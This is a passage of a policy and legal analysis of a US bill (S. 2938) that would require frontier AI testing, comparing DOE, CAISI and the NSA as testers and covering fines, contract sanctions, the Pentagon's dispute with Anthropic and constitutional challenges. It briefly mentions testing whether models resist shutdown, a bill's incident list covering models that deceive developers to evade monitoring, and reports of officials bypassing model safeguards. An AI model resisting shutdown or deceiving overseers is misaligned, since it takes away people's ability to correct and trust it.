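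DOE's record as a regulator is only somewhat reassuring. It sets minimum efficiency standards for refrigerators, furnaces and other appliances, so it knows how to write a rule for a commercial product and test against it. But a laboratory can measure a refrigerator's electricity use in much the same way every year, and DOE has never had to judge whether commercial software is safe for the public. Its hazard categories for nuclear facilities, which require stronger safeguards at more dangerous facilities, are a closer precedent. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar scale for AI, which NIST, DOE's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would work on together.

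The lack of new money is a more immediate problem. Laboratory scientists mostly work on projects that already have a sponsor, and users already wait in line for the supercomputers. The Genesis Mission would probably have the most AI specialists to spare.

### CAISI's people and methods

CAISI has the experience that DOE would have to acquire. It had completed 40 evaluations by May 2026, and it has working relationships with the leading American developers and a staff that understands their products. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, describes the office as small but widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI.

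Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the American and British testers with identifying specific vulnerabilities and testing the company's assumptions about monitoring and response. Anthropic also found that government red teams did better work when they had deeper access to its systems. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer decides how much access to give, but S. 2938 would shift that decision to the government.

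CAISI has fallen behind the UK's AISI by another measure, the number of vulnerabilities that AI companies publicly credit to each. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI may have reported problems that the companies could not or did not publish, so this count is a rough guide, but it is consistent with the difference in resources.

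Good tests also take time to build. In February 2025 the office announced a partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI. The partnership's first benchmark, DualChem, appeared 20 months later. It has 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically got half the answers right, and the best got about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose.

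The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. These are sensible precautions for a test that might decide who can sell to the government. In November 2026 the office also published a draft on measuring "uplift", or how much a model helps someone beyond what that person already knows, and asked for public comment (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). A classified DOE program could not easily get criticism of its methods from so many people.

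CAISI needs help from other agencies for the most secret work. NIST has it lead unclassified evaluations and coordinate with DOE, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies on other evaluations. CAISI's agreements with developers allow classified testing, but for a nuclear evaluation it would still need NNSA to provide the questions and people cleared to judge the answers.

### CAISI's budget and legal standing

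The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts CAISI's fiscal 2026 funding at about $15 million. This is a $10 million appropriation plus half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which CAISI is spending over two years. IFP also estimated what CAISI would need for the tasks that the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan assigns to it.

| Version of CAISI | Cost per year | What it could do |
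|---|---|---|
| Current | About $15 million | Some of its assigned tasks |
| "Limited" | $26 million | Basic evaluations and standards, core tests of new American and foreign models |
| "Equipped" | $84 million | All assigned tasks, with broader and more frequent testing |

The "equipped" budget includes $24.6 million to develop evaluations and standards, $13.7 million to run evaluations and follow the field, $10.2 million to share findings and work with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million to bring experts into government. Support staff, contractors, overhead and computing make up the rest. The institute assumed that each technical employee would cost about $350,000 a year, including overhead. It budgeted computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, which comes to less than $6 million.

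The administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to the cost of the "limited" version. IFP points out that officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. IFP's estimate is probably low for mandatory testing, because it covers a voluntary office. An office that approved models would also need staff to meet deadlines, explain refusals and defend its decisions in court.

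Other proposals would cost more. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks CAISI will need close to $100 million a year. He and Lori Trahan wrote a broad discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would authorize that amount. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged "CAISI+" with its own high-security computing facilities, which would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. DOE already has secure facilities, so the government could save much of the setup cost if CAISI used them.

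Congress has not yet established CAISI by law. Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would do so and authorize $20 million a year for the office, and the House science committee approved it unanimously in late June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). There is no sign that Congress has passed the bill since.

Accounts differ on why the committee settled for $20 million. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026), Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million and withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's sources said a procedural rule that limits new spending had stopped larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have backed the increase,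 and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the committee in July that CAISI could use more resources to recruit testers who earn more in industry.

A statute would also give the office some protection from the White House, which has intervened repeatedly. In April 2026 it removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's head, partly out of hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. In June it stopped the office from publishing its assessments of models. Later that month Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote a letter asking for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He addressed it to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, not to the Commerce Secretary, who nominally oversees CAISI.

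CAISI appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models only days before the June export controls took Mythos and Fable offline, but Transformer found that the tests had little influence on what the administration did. The decision came out of a struggle among the Treasury Secretary, the White House chief of staff and others with access to the president. H.R. 9363 would make CAISI harder to abolish, but would not require anyone to act on its test results or any developer to submit a model.

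### The NSA as gatekeeper

The June order's benchmarks measure hacking ability, and the NSA is the natural place in government to look for hacking expertise. It breaks into foreign networks, defends the government's classified networks, and routinely handles secret material. Neither CAISI nor a DOE laboratory has as much practice judging whether an attack would work against a well-defended target.

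Developers' lawyers worry about how the agency would reach its decisions. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the threshold for a covered model is secret, so a company may not know in advance whether its model exceeds it, and the public cannot comment on it as it could on most federal standards. A foreign developer would also have to give an unreleased model to an American spy agency. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, notes that the government has to share results only "as appropriate" and has no deadline for responding. A developer that disagreed with its designation would have little evidence to challenge it.

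The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the benchmark missed a new style of attack, or a model did well only because it had seen similar problems in training, no outside expert could notice. The director has slightly less control than this objection implies, since the Treasury and CISA also helped build the benchmarks and the director must consult other officials before deciding. But those officials all work for the same president and see the same classified material, so their advice is a poor substitute for an outside check.

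The federation would remedy this by having federally funded research and development centers assess the standards. These laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, each work mainly for one government sponsor. They have secure facilities, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access.

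This would help with technical errors more than with political ones. The centers it names do much of their work for the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, so a center that embarrassed the NSA would be criticizing an important customer. Nearly all of DOE's laboratories have the same legal form as these centers and could offer a second opinion from a different department, but the labs' Genesis Mission agreements would weaken the claim that they have no stake in developers' success.

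### DOE, CAISI and the NSA compared

| | DOE | CAISI | NSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | Nuclear secrets, classified supercomputers | Leads unclassified work and needs partners for the rest | Top secret intelligence, classified networks |
| Technical staff | Over 40,000 researchers, most in other fields | Few, but specialists in frontier models | Deep hacking expertise |
| Independence from the White House | Limited, though contractors run most laboratories | Weakest, with no statute and repeated interference | Limited, and secrecy hides any pressure |
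| Conflict of interest | Promotes AI and works with developers | Supports industry and needs developers' consent | May want to use the flaws a model finds |
| Speed | Has to build a program in 90 days | Already testing | Already making decisions, with no deadline for a reply |

Security clearances should matter less in choosing the agency than they seem to. They are essential for testing whether a model can improve on a weapon design, but much less important for testing whether it resists shutdown or can break into ordinary business software. An agency can also bring in cleared colleagues more easily than it can hire a team that knows how to get the best performance out of a frontier model. This favors having CAISI lead most tests, with NNSA handling the nuclear ones and the NSA handling tests of the most advanced hacking.

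All three agencies are weak on independence, because the president can remove the Energy Secretary, the Commerce Secretary and the NSA's director. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues that cuts to agencies and the administration's openness to outside interests undermine trust in its capacity to oversee AI at all. DOE has a small advantage because universities and companies run most of its laboratories under contract. A White House official therefore cannot simply dismiss a laboratory scientist, and the laboratories can pay more than the civil service scale allows. But DOE controls what its program reports and could overrule the scientists.

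CAISI's conflict of interest differs from DOE's but is no easier to remove. The Commerce Department exists to help American business, and CAISI's official duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. NIST has also joined the Genesis Mission, through centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure, according to a NIST (2026) announcement. Testing is also voluntary, so a developer that finds CAISI too critical can stop cooperating. A legal duty to participate would remove that last pressure whichever agency ran the tests.

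The NSA's conflict of interest is the least visible. The agency breaks into foreign computers, so it can use software flaws that nobody has fixed, while hospitals and utilities want those flaws made public quickly. The NSA also has a defensive mission, and there is no public evidence that it has withheld a flaw found through the framework, though outsiders would have no way to know if it had.

These arrangements may change again. In October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Under the plan, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let the leading developers set up their own body for safety and security standards (Daws, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026).

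### How the legal route limits the choice

A president who imposes a contract condition without Congress has to use existing offices and money. CAISI is the convenient choice because it has agreements with developers, has arranged to help GSA with evaluations, and belongs to NIST, whose security standards federal agencies follow. Agencies can also pay CAISI for evaluation work under the Economy Act, which allows one agency to buy services from another. IFP considers these payments a stopgap that would not fund even a "limited" CAISI.

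Agencies that buy models would have to do some testing themselves, because CAISI can report what a model can do but not whether a particular use is safe. The Department of Veterans Affairs might want to know how often a model misreads a patient's record, while the Pentagon might care more about whether an enemy could manipulate the model. An order could also assign work to DOE or the NSA. But the NSA's secret threshold would work badly in federal purchasing, because a losing bidder can formally protest and the agency has to justify its decision.

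Congress can assign the testing to any agency, divide it among several, and fund it. The TEST AI Act of 2023 would have had NIST and DOE jointly develop testbeds for AI systems, according to the Office of Senator Luján's *TEST AI Act One Pager* (2023). H.R. 9363 would keep CAISI in Commerce for now but require a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Transformer's sources said some lawmakers had considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State, partly because Commerce's mission of economic growth can conflict with safety.

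S. 2938 names only DOE, but it would not prevent DOE from using CAISI's staff as outside assessors or adopting CAISI's methods. That would be the quickest way to meet the 90-day deadline, if Commerce agreed and the work were funded. Congress could make the arrangement more dependable by writing it into the bill. It could also require publication of unclassified findings, so that a later administration could not quietly stop the testing.

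The bill treats DOE's role as provisional, since the plan due on day 360 must address whether permanent oversight needs a new office, a new agency or more funding. DOE would thus advise Congress on whether another agency should take over its program. The department has an obvious reason to prefer more funding, and the bill does not require a second opinion.

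## Penalties, lost contracts and court challenges

S. 2938 has one sanction for a developer that refuses to work with DOE or releases a covered model without doing so. Under section 4(c), the developer "shall be fined not less than $1,000,000 per day of the violation", with no maximum. A violation lasting a year would cost the developer at least $365 million.

### How large the fine is for a leading laboratory

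The minimum fine of $1 million a day adds up to $365 million a year, which is 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $36.5 billion. OpenAI ended 2025 with annualized revenue of just over $20 billion, and the leading laboratories have grown quickly since. Epoch AI's figures imply that Anthropic spent about $1 million on computing and infrastructure every 15 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, a year of minimum fines would equal about 0.1% of its 2025 revenue of roughly $400 billion.

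| Company's annual revenue | Minimum for 30 days, as a share | Minimum for a year, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 60% | 730% |
| $20 billion | 0.15% | 1.8% |
| $36.5 billion | 0.08% | 1% |
| $400 billion | 0.008% | 0.09% |

The first row matters because the bill also covers companies that "substantially modify" a large model. A flat minimum fine could bankrupt one of these companies within weeks, while a leading laboratory might treat it as a cost of doing business. A company with revenue of $36.5 billion a year takes in $100 million a day. If a new model would raise that revenue by much more than 1%, releasing it in defiance of DOE could bring in more than the minimum fine.

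A court could impose far more than the minimum of $1 million a day, but the bill lists no factors, such as the company's size or the danger of the model, for judges to use in setting the amount. Openly breaking federal law would also alarm the company's customers and investors, and shareholders could sue directors who had knowingly chosen to do it. For a large company, these consequences would probably matter more than the minimum penalty.

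### Gaps in the penalty clause

Section 4(c) is a single sentence, so courts would have to fill in most of the procedure from general law.

| Question the bill leaves open | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Who imposes the fine? | Probably a federal court, after the Justice Department sues. No clause lets DOE impose it. |
| Is it civil or criminal? | Unclear |
| Does intent matter? | Perhaps not if the fine is civil. In a criminal case, courts usually require that the defendant knew the relevant facts. |
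| Does the company get a warning? | Not necessarily. Fines could accrue before DOE complained. |
| Can it appeal? | It could appeal a court's judgment, but the bill provides no way to contest a DOE request in advance. |
| Can a court stop a release? | Possibly, though the bill does not mention it |

Congress usually writes "liable for a civil penalty" when it wants a civil penalty, and "shall be fined" is more typical of criminal statutes. But the bill has no prison term and does not call a violation an offense. If the fine is criminal, prosecutors would have to prove the violation beyond a reasonable doubt, and a jury would have to decide how many days it lasted. The Supreme Court required the jury finding in *Southern Union v. United States* (2012), after a judge fined a gas company for storing mercury without a permit. The law allowed up to $50,000 a day, but the jury had never decided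 how long the storage went on.

Counting the days of a violation could be hard in a civil case too. A company that runs a model on its own servers provides access every day, so its violation continues until it withdraws the model or satisfies DOE. A company that publishes the weights could argue that it released the model only on the day it uploaded them, and so owes $1 million. DOE could reply that the company also breaches its duty to participate every day it refuses. It is unclear whether a company that breaches both that duty and the release ban owes one fine or two.

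When a developer plans to release a model's weights openly, a court order blocking the release would be more useful than any fine, because nobody can recall the copies afterward. Many regulatory statutes let an agency or the attorney general ask a court for such an order, but S. 2938 does not. The Supreme Court has sometimes allowed the government an injunction that a statute did not expressly provide, as it did in a 1960 case about a steel company filling a river with waste. The Justice Department could rely on that case, and a developer could respond that Congress considered the remedy and chose a fine.

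In its May 2026 letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation divided enforcement duties more clearly than S. 2938 does. The office it wanted Congress to create in the Commerce Department would impose civil penalties for administrative failures, refer false statements to the Federal Trade Commission, and refer willful crimes to the Justice Department. A few sentences assigning duties this way would close several of the gaps in S. 2938.

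### What enforces a contract condition

The government can enforce a contract condition without imposing a fine or proving a violation in court. An agency cannot award the contract to a company that lacks the required approval. The company can bid again once it gets that approval.

The agency can terminate almost any contract the company already holds. It can do so for the government's convenience, paying for the work done so far, or for cause if the company has broken a term. A termination for cause goes into a record that other agencies consult before they buy.

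Suspension and debarment are broader, because they exclude a company from new contracts throughout the executive branch. A suspension is temporary and usually lasts while officials investigate, while a debarment generally lasts no more than three years. Officials may use either only to protect the government, not to punish a company, and must give the company notice and a chance to respond. A company that tampered with a test would therefore be a much stronger candidate for either than an honest company whose model failed one.

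False certification carries the largest financial risk. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15 to 30% of the money recovered. This would give a researcher a strong reason to come forward if they knew that a company had sent CAISI one version of a model and sold agencies another. If a court treated the whole value of a $200 million contract as the loss, the company would owe $600 million. Fines at the minimum rate under S. 2938 would take more than a year and a half to reach that sum.

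The government would have to show that the false statement was material, meaning that it could have affected the decision to pay. An explicit greenlight requirement would help the government's case, but the case would be weaker if the agency kept paying after it learned the truth.

### The value of federal AI business

All of these remedies depend on how much a company wants to sell to the government, and direct federal sales are small for a leading laboratory. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. At $100 million a year, such an agreement would be about 0.3% of the revenue of a company that brings in $36.5 billion. Civilian agencies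 paid even less at first, because OpenAI and Anthropic each offered them a year's access for $1.

Indirect sales are worth much more. Defense contractors build models into their own products, and a company that sells to both agencies and private customers may prefer to use one model for both. Anthropic told the court that a ban on doing business with federal agencies and defense contractors would cut its revenue from Pentagon-related customers by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted it, worried about the government's actions. One partner had already switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

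Anthropic made this forecast for its own lawsuit, though the government did not rebut it. The forecast was also based on a harsher sanction than the May letter proposed, because the Pentagon had ordered its contractors to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. A developer that failed to meet an ordinary contract condition would lose its federal customers and some business from companies that resell its models to agencies, but the loss would probably be well short of "multiple billions".

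### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

The dispute behind that lawsuit was about limits on military use, not safety testing, but it is the best evidence of how exclusion affects a frontier developer. Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its models without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated a company as a danger to national security when the second implied it was essential.

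Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the ban on business between Anthropic and military contractors. In March Hegseth formally designated the company under two laws, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude.

Other agencies followed within days. GSA took Anthropic's models off its USAi platform. NNSA, the part of DOE that had helped Anthropic build its nuclear safeguard, paused work that used the company's models and issued stop-work orders. That is a bad sign for S. 2938, which would rely on DOE to work with developers even when another department was in a dispute with them.

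Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo, arguing that Anthropic could alter the model's guardrails and weights and might disable the model during a military operation. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the administration, defended the Pentagon's concern in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that the Pentagon faces operational uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

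Anthropic answered that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it. It also considered AI too unreliable for autonomous weapons and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic sued in both, and the courts reached opposite results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused a law aimed at saboteurs. The evidence included an email in which Michael told the company "we are very close here" the day after Hegseth had finalized the designation. Her ruling also covered the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but it left the Pentagon free to choose another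 supplier by lawful means.

In April, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court contrasted military needs during an active conflict with a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". On September 25, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

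According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the 2018 law on supply chain security to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic has no remote "kill switch", but reasoned that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon cannot use the same version forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was about deceptive sabotage, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

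The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still pending in November. Morse expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

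Anthropic lost defense business because of the exclusion and estimated its losses in the billions of dollars, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But it kept both of its restrictions and continued selling to the public. Parts of the government still wanted its products, and by April the NSA and NASA were reportedly starting to use Mythos. An agency that badly needs a model will find it hard to enforce a ban on it.

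The case only partly tests whether financial pressure works, because Judge Lin's order blocked the harshest measures after a month. A testing condition would require less of companies than Hegseth demanded, and the largest American developers already let CAISI test their models voluntarily, so most would probably comply. The condition would have the least effect on a company that objected on principle or earned little from the government. The dispute also shows that an administration can use its purchasing power to weaken safeguards. The Pentagon dropped a supplier for keeping limits on its model, and a later administration could rewrite a testing condition just as readily.

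### The Fable 5 directive

The executive branch can also restrict access to a company's models, which is a stronger tool than excluding the company from contracts. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered it to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic disabled them for all customers, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, and an online service cannot easily check its users' citizenship, so Americans lost access too.

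Accounts differ on the reason for the order. According to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026), officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the models' safeguards. But Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, says another company made the discovery and alerted officials who had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. Sexton objects that no systematic evaluation had found Fable riskier than its rivals, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar abilities but faced no such order. Anthropic said it had taken the models offline to comply with the directive, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

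Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month and that access began to return on July 1. The administration did not explain its decision or describe what had made the models safer, according to Sexton. No court ruling on the directive is on record. A challenge would have been difficult because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export decisions from the usual review of agency action and leaves companies mainly with constitutional claims.

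The directive cut off all sales of Anthropic's two newest models at once, and they were unavailable for about 19 days. Under S. 2938, the minimum fine for a violation of that length would be $19 million, but the company could keep selling while the fine accrued. However, export controls would not give the government the regular access to weights and training data that S. 2938 would, so officials who stop a model based on a phone call may know little about it.

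S. 2938 would leave this power in place. DOE could send a bad test result to the Commerce Department, which could then issue another export directive. A developer that met the bill's requirement by taking part in DOE's testing might find a few days later that, in practice, it also needed Commerce's approval.

### Trade secrets and warrantless demands

A developer could raise several constitutional objections to the mandate, in its own lawsuit or as a defense when the government tried to collect the fine. Most of them concern details that Congress could change.

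The materials DOE could request are among the industry's most valuable trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data to register its pesticides. The agency could later disclose some of the data and use it to evaluate competitors' products.

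The result depended on what Monsanto could reasonably expect when it handed over the data. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed confidentiality, so breaking that guarantee could be a taking. After 1978 companies knew from the law how the agency would use their data, and those that still applied for registration accepted those uses. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could seek payment but could not block the program.

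DOE would argue that developers, like Monsanto after 1978, would know the terms before releasing a model. It could add that testing a model in secret does not destroy the value of its trade secrets. Developers have two good replies. The first is that the bill contains no confidentiality terms for them to accept. The second is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat the right to sell an ordinary product such as raisins as a special benefit that the government can exchange for property. The government would answer that a frontier model is more like Monsanto's pesticides than like raisins, at least if it can help someone make a weapon.

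The taking claim would be weak while the secrets stayed inside DOE, and much stronger if DOE passed them to a competitor or let them leak. It would also be stronger for models trained before the law existed. Since the remedy is money, a court might let the testing continue and order the government to pay a very large sum from public funds.

The objection about searches rests on *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). The city required hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Supreme Court struck down the rule because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. The Court makes an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms and mining, but it declined to add hotels.

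S. 2938 has the same defect, because a developer that thinks a request is too broad cannot contest it before the fine starts. The government could reply that DOE would be asking for records rather than searching a building, and that a developer could object when the Justice Department sued. But a developer that waited six months for a ruling and lost would owe more than $180 million. Since *Ex parte Young* in 1908, the Supreme Court has recognized that penalties can be heavy enough to unfairly deter a company from going to court.

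The government would have trouble showing that AI is a closely regulated industry, because little federal law has governed it. This is probably the developers' best objection, but Congress could easily meet it by letting a developer challenge a request in court and suspending the fine until the judge ruled.

### Publishing weights as speech

In the 1990s, researchers challenged export rules that required a license to publish encryption software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to express ideas to one another. A developer could argue that model weights deserve the same protection, and that the release ban is a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. Courts view such rules with great suspicion.

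Weights are harder to defend as expression than source code is, because they are billions of numbers that nobody reads. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order addressed what the program did. DOE would make the same argument about a model that can break into computer networks. It could add that the mandate only requires developers to participate in the program, so no official would judge a model's content before its release.

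The missing deadline weakens that answer. When governments required licenses to show films, the Supreme Court insisted on prompt decisions and quick access to a court, and S. 2938 provides neither. A group that publishes model weights for free would be the most sympathetic challenger, since its release looks more like publishing than selling a service. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers would have a weaker claim.

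### The size of the fine and the right to a jury

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the government tried to keep all $357,144 in cash that a traveler was taking out of the country without declaring it. The Supreme Court found this grossly disproportionate to the offense, since the money was legal and his only crime was failing to report it.

A leading laboratory would struggle to make this argument after hiding a dangerous model from DOE. The government could point to the possible harm, and a fine of 1% of revenue is not obviously harsh. The Supreme Court has also never decided whether the clause protects corporations. But a small company that modified a covered model and overlooked a questionnaire would owe at least $30 million after a month, and the bill would not let a judge impose less. A court could refuse to apply the minimum to that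 company without striking it down for everyone. A sliding scale based on revenue would avoid this problem and make the fine more meaningful for the largest developers.

The last objection depends on who imposes the fine. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court reviewed a $300,000 fraud penalty imposed by the Securities and Exchange Commission's own judge. It held that the defendants had a right to a jury because the penalty resembled what a court could award in a traditional fraud case. Developers would cite *Jarkesy* if DOE tried to fine them through its own hearings. The government could answer that a duty to join a testing program has no equivalent in traditional law, and that the Court had earlier let an agency fine employers for breaking new workplace safety rules. DOE could avoid the dispute by leaving the Justice Department to collect fines through the courts, which is the most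 likely reading of the bill.

### Contract terms that reach outside the contract

A company has no general right to a federal contract, so the government can attach terms it could not impose by law. The main constitutional limit comes from *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), in which the Supreme Court struck down Congress's requirement that groups receiving money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government may decide what its money pays for, but it may not use it to control what a recipient says outside the funded program.

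A condition that covered only the models agencies buy would clearly fall within the program, though the president may lack the power to impose it without Congress. The version in the May letter is more open to challenge because it could also cover models that no agency uses. But the 2013 ruling protects speech and does not forbid every condition on conduct outside the program. A developer would first have to persuade a court that releasing a model is speech, which would revive the argument over whether code counts as speech. Developers of open-weight models would again have the best chance. The government would reply that a safety test does not require developers to state a belief and applies equally to every large developer.

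The two Anthropic rulings both suggest that a testing clause published in advance and applied to every bidder would be much easier to defend than a punishment of one company announced on social media. The appeals court rejected Anthropic's free speech claim because it found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not for its views. Judge Lin saw retaliation, but she distinguished the government's power as a buyer from its power as a sovereign, and treated the order that other companies shun Anthropic as a use of sovereign power.

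## Later bills that would require testing

Many of the legal weaknesses in S. 2938 exist because Hawley and Blumenthal left out certain procedures. Bills from 2026 include some of these procedures, such as deadlines, hearings and limits on how long the government can delay a model. The 2026 bills also rely mainly on the Commerce Department instead of DOE, and several would let the government block a model because of what it can do.

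### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026, two days after President Trump signed the order on voluntary testing. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists separate titles on workforce, cybersecurity, research and frontier AI. The frontier AI title would have required developers to write safety frameworks and hire outside auditors. Government testing would have stayed voluntary, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

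The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that a developer could have owed $1 million per violation. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, objected that the audits would put trade secrets at risk. The draft would also have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI thought Congress should not pass the draft as written, but would have welcomed a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

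On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with some changes. The June draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue, while the July bill applies its basic duties to companies of any size. The July bill's list of reportable incidents also includes models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring, which the Future of Privacy Forum had pointed out were missing from the June draft's list. But the new bill gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation, which Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

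### Which developers need an auditor

The FRONTIER Act uses the same compute threshold as S. 2938, 10^26 operations, and then adds duties as a company's revenue and spending grow. Both are totals for the preceding 36 months and include affiliates. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes three tiers:

- Any company that has trained a model above the threshold, or started to, must publish a report on the model's abilities, restrictions and risks by the time it deploys the model. It must also report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department.
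- A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it has done so. It must report catastrophic risks from its models, including models it uses only internally.
- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department.

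Anthropic would easily meet the spending test for the top tier, while DeepSeek would owe nothing for V4-Pro, which is below the compute threshold.

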